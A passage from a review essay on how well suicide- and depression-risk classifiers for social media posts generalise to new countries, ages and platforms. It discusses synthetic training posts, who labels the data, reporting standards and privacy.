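Symptom grounding addresses misleading cues but does little for unfamiliar expressions, because the detectors learn symptoms from example posts. Nguyen and colleagues took most of their useful examples from 127 mental health subreddits, and removing those posts lowered the detectors' F1 by nearly 0.23 on average. An Indian user who writes about "tension" may therefore trigger none of the nine detectors. All three test datasets also came from Reddit, so the study shows transfer between ways of choosing users, not between countries or platforms.

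### Training on posts from before a diagnosis

People with a diagnosis often write about antidepressants, therapists and hospital appointments. A classifier can learn to recognise patients by these words and then miss people with the same illness who have never seen a doctor. Training only on posts written before the diagnosis removes many of these cues, which should help most where care is scarce or stigma keeps people from seeking it.

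But everyone in such a dataset eventually received a diagnosis and mentioned it online, so the method adds nobody from the missing groups. The dates are also unreliable, because someone who writes "I have depression" may have been diagnosed a week ago or ten years ago.

In Nguyen and colleagues' results, a similar kind of filtering brought no obvious advantage. RSDD leaves out posts from mental health forums and eRisk keeps them, but BERT scored 0.82 on TRT after training on RSDD and 0.83 after training on eRisk, which has far fewer users. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison gives only a rough indication of the filtering's effect.

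For suicide, the equivalent is to train on what people wrote before their first suicidal post. Shing and colleagues did this with Reddit posts, and Blum and colleagues with posts from the Dutch teenagers' forum. Both teams tested their models on users of the platform they had trained on, so it remains unclear whether the method helps a classifier work elsewhere.

### Synthetic posts

A language model can write posts about subjects that real datasets lack. In *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, Ghanadian (2025) compiled 23 risk factors from 51 reviews of psychological research and searched for them in three Reddit collections. None of the collections had suicidal posts about immigration, dementia or the death of a loved one, and only one had any about racism.

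Some of these zeros are hard to believe. The program matched posts to topics using a few seed words, and "mom" and "dad" were seed words for family problems, so a post about a father's death could easily have ended up there. The search probably exaggerates the gaps, though rare topics may well be underrepresented.

GPT-3.5 then generated suicidal and non-suicidal posts about all 23 factors. Two people checked the labels and changed about 10 per cent of them. The table shows results for ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, after training on real Maryland posts, synthetic posts or a mixture of both.

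| Test posts | Measure | Real | Synthetic | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Real | F1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Synthetic | Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | F1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The real test set was a fifth of 490 users, or 98 people, so accuracies of 0.87 and 0.88 mean 13 and 12 errors. The mixture removed only one error, yet F1 rose by 0.04, which is odd. If both F1 scores are for the suicidal class, the figures fit only if the first model's 13 errors were all missed suicidal users and the second model's 12 were all false alarms. The first model's scores came from an earlier study, which may have calculated F1 differently. Either way, the gain on real posts is too small to rely on.

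The rise from 0.70 to 0.90 is weaker evidence about real people's posts, though it looks more impressive, because language models wrote the test posts. For a classifier trained on the mixture, this was close to an in-domain test. The classifier may have learned the rare topics or just how language models write about suicide. Vocabulary variety was unusually uniform across the synthetic posts, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on one measure, compared with 0.17 for the Maryland posts. The model trained only on synthetic posts also lost 15 points of accuracy when tested on real ones.

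GPT-3.5's synthetic posts about immigration reflect its assumptions about how an immigrant would write. If those assumptions are wrong, generating more posts will reinforce the mistake. Changing a persona's nationality and language did not solve this problem in Xu and Abdullah's simulated interviews about depression. One small model made many errors in Bengali, and 77 per cent of them were the more serious kind, between patients in different severity categories.

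Synthetic text may be more useful for reducing how much private data training requires. Ghanadian and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model trained on synthetic posts plus 30 per cent of the Maryland training data did as well as or better than one trained on the full set. Synthetic text can also supply examples for symptom detectors. In *SynSym* (2026), adding synthetic examples to real ones raised macro F1 on three depression datasets by 0.007 to 0.019, but on two of them the gain was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

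### Who labels the posts

Representative posts help little if their labels are wrong. Roy and colleagues describe an American health care algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients because it used the cost of past care as a proxy label for medical need. Adding data from more Black patients, labeled the same way, would not have corrected the error.

Written guidelines can have a similar effect. For *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, two coders marked a post as suicidal if it contained an overt intention, a past attempt or a concrete plan. They agreed closely, partly because such a rule is easy to apply. Under this rule, a post such as "too much tension, only God can help me now" would count as non-suicidal whatever its writer meant. Guidelines adapted to a culture would list its indirect expressions of suicidal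 intent and explain when coders should treat them as warnings.

Local clinicians are the obvious people to write those guidelines, but expert labels usually come from very few places. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) is unusually open about this. One psychiatrist at McLean Hospital in Massachusetts wrote its severity scale, rated all 516 posts and wrote the clinical instructions for the AI models it tested. Two colleagues from the same department checked the ratings without pay. Their agreement can show that the scale is clear to psychiatrists at McLean, but not that psychiatrists in Lagos or Manila would rate the posts the same way.

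Some teams have labelled local posts. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset* (Buyanov, 2026) describes more than 50,000 Russian social media texts labelled for signs of suicidal thinking and signs against it. The data and instructions are public. For *CNSocialDepress* (2025), four researchers with expertise in psychology relabelled posts from an older Chinese depression dataset, and some users received a different label. The two sets of labels followed different schemes, so the changes show that a user's label can depend on the scheme, but they don't prove that the new labels are better.

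Labels from several countries can also improve a model. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same English posts for hate speech. BERTweet, a language model, predicted each country's labels better when it was trained on all five countries' labels together, by 1.4 to 7.2 points of macro F1. Part of the gain may come from having five labels per post instead of one.

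Suicide risk is only partly comparable to hate speech. Whether a post is hateful depends partly on how readers in a country take it, so their disagreement is informative, but whether a writer is suicidal doesn't depend on readers. A British reader's label for a British writer's post is better than an American's only if it is closer to what the writer would have told a clinician, and researchers can find that out only by asking some of the writers.

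People who have been suicidal may recognise hints that clinicians miss, especially in their own language or age group, but they seem to have labelled few datasets, if any. Reading hundreds of suicidal posts could harm them, so they would need support, pay and, like the psychiatrists in *Beyond the Flag*, the freedom to stop at any point.

### Remedies tested on suicide data in a new population

Nguyen and colleagues tested symptom grounding only on depression, and Ghanadian tested synthetic posts on the Reddit dataset that also supplied the real training posts. Kaminsky's study of SAIPH, the Twitter classifier that scores themes such as hopelessness before it estimates risk, comes closest to testing a remedy on suicidal thoughts in new people. The study's two Canadian groups had average ages of 19 and 49. García-Martínez and colleagues list AUCs between 0.71 and 0.87, and a combined AUC of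 0.80 for identifying people with more serious suicidal thoughts.

These figures are based on the few participants who reported such thoughts. Kaminsky also did not test a classifier without the themes on the same people, so it is unclear whether SAIPH worked because of the themes.

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) compared BERT with a voting system that combines several models. BERT had an F1 of 97.4 on explicit Reddit posts and 93.9 on a dataset of implicit statements, while the voting system scored 98.0 and 99.7. This is encouraging for detecting indirect language, but the comparison doesn't involve a new country, race or age group.

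Training on labelled data from the new population has been more practical. It raised AUC in Pall and Yadav's audit, though perhaps partly by teaching the models what the new labels meant. For suicide, researchers have trained usable classifiers on Lebanese helpline calls and Dutch teenagers' posts. They didn't test a classifier trained elsewhere on the same calls or posts, so the advantage of local data over imported data remains unmeasured.

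### What developers should report

Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, reviewed 135 papers from five years of language-technology research. Half relied only on standard measures such as accuracy and F1, and more than half included no human evaluation. In a random sample of 60 papers, the researchers placed 68 per cent at the exploratory stage, 32 per cent at the validation stage and none at the stage of testing for real use.

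They propose that stronger claims should require more evidence. An exploratory study can report accuracy on old data. A validated tool needs external tests and expert judgement, and a tool in use needs monitoring for harm, unequal performance and changes in language. For tools that assess people, they also ask whether the scores agree with other measures of the same condition and differ from measures of other conditions. A suicide-risk classifier whose scores track general distress as closely as suicidal thoughts would fail the second requirement, and an F1 score on SDD would not show this.

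Arnaout and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is untested and does not specify detailed measures. For a suicide-risk classifier, a useful minimum would be to report the number of at-risk people in each group, along with recall, false-alarm rate and calibration, with margins of error for all three. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, already recommends checks by subgroup, according to the second part of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*. If a developer has too few people in a group to test, the report should say so plainly, for example "not tested on people over 65" or "not tested on posts in Tagalog".

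Developers can use results broken down by group to improve their tools. Arnaout and colleagues describe an online tool that helps people reframe negative thoughts, though it doesn't detect suicide risk. When its developers compared results by age, they found that it helped users aged 13 to 17 less than others, so they made its suggestions simpler and more casual. In a follow-up trial, teenagers found the new version more helpful, and other users' results didn't change.

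However, a gap between groups isn't enough to identify its cause. One group may simply include more people whose risk is hard to detect. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) examines such problems in prediction generally. When the same information implied different risks in different groups, models were miscalibrated for some groups unless they had access to group membership. This favours including the writer's country in a classifier's input, if it is known.

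### Privacy and access

Few datasets record the writers' country, race or age, so often nobody checks whether the data are representative. Race, sexuality and religion are sensitive, and a record linking them to suicide risk could do serious harm if it leaked.

Guessing users' demographics from their text avoids having to ask them, but the errors can make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of at-risk users, and a program assigns membership correctly for 82 per cent of people, the accuracy of the race classifier that Aguirre and colleagues used. Only about a third of the people it places in the group belong there. If the risk classifier's true recall is 0.4 in the group and 0.8 outside it, the measured values will be about 0.67 and 0.79, so a gap of 40 points will appear to be 12.

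Volunteers can state their own demographics, answer a clinical questionnaire and consent to the use of their posts. This makes them the cleanest source of test data, though people who agree to share their accounts may differ from those who refuse. Recruiters would need quotas for older people and for men, who are the minority in most studies that report gender.

Collecting public posts has become harder since 2023, when Twitter ended free access to its data interface and Reddit began charging for large-scale use. A team repeating the seven-country study with more Nigerians would have to pay more than the original researchers did to gather seven years of tweets.

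Existing data are also hard to share. Garg and colleagues write that the notes behind their clinical dataset are open only to researchers who complete training and sign an agreement, which favours well-resourced institutions. GroupLens has withheld the seven-country dataset to protect users' identities. The smallest groups are the hardest to protect, because someone who knows that a dataset includes 15 depressed Nigerians who tweet in English with their location attached has few accounts to search. The researchers could instead keep the posts private, run other teams' classifiers on them and release only the scores.

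The most serious objection to representative data is that collecting them requires monitoring more people. García-Martínez and colleagues point out that many people write about distress online because it feels anonymous or informal, and that automated detection may violate that expectation. Better recall can also endanger people who have reason to fear the police or who live in countries that prosecute attempted suicide, so they may reasonably prefer that a classifier work badly on them.

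That objection applies more to training, which can require posts from hundreds of thousands of people who never agreed to it, than to testing. A few hundred at-risk volunteers per group, recruited with local clinicians and told what will happen to their data, would be enough to show whether a classifier finds most of them. If a developer can't recruit them because people in the group don't want the system, that is a reason not to use it for that group.
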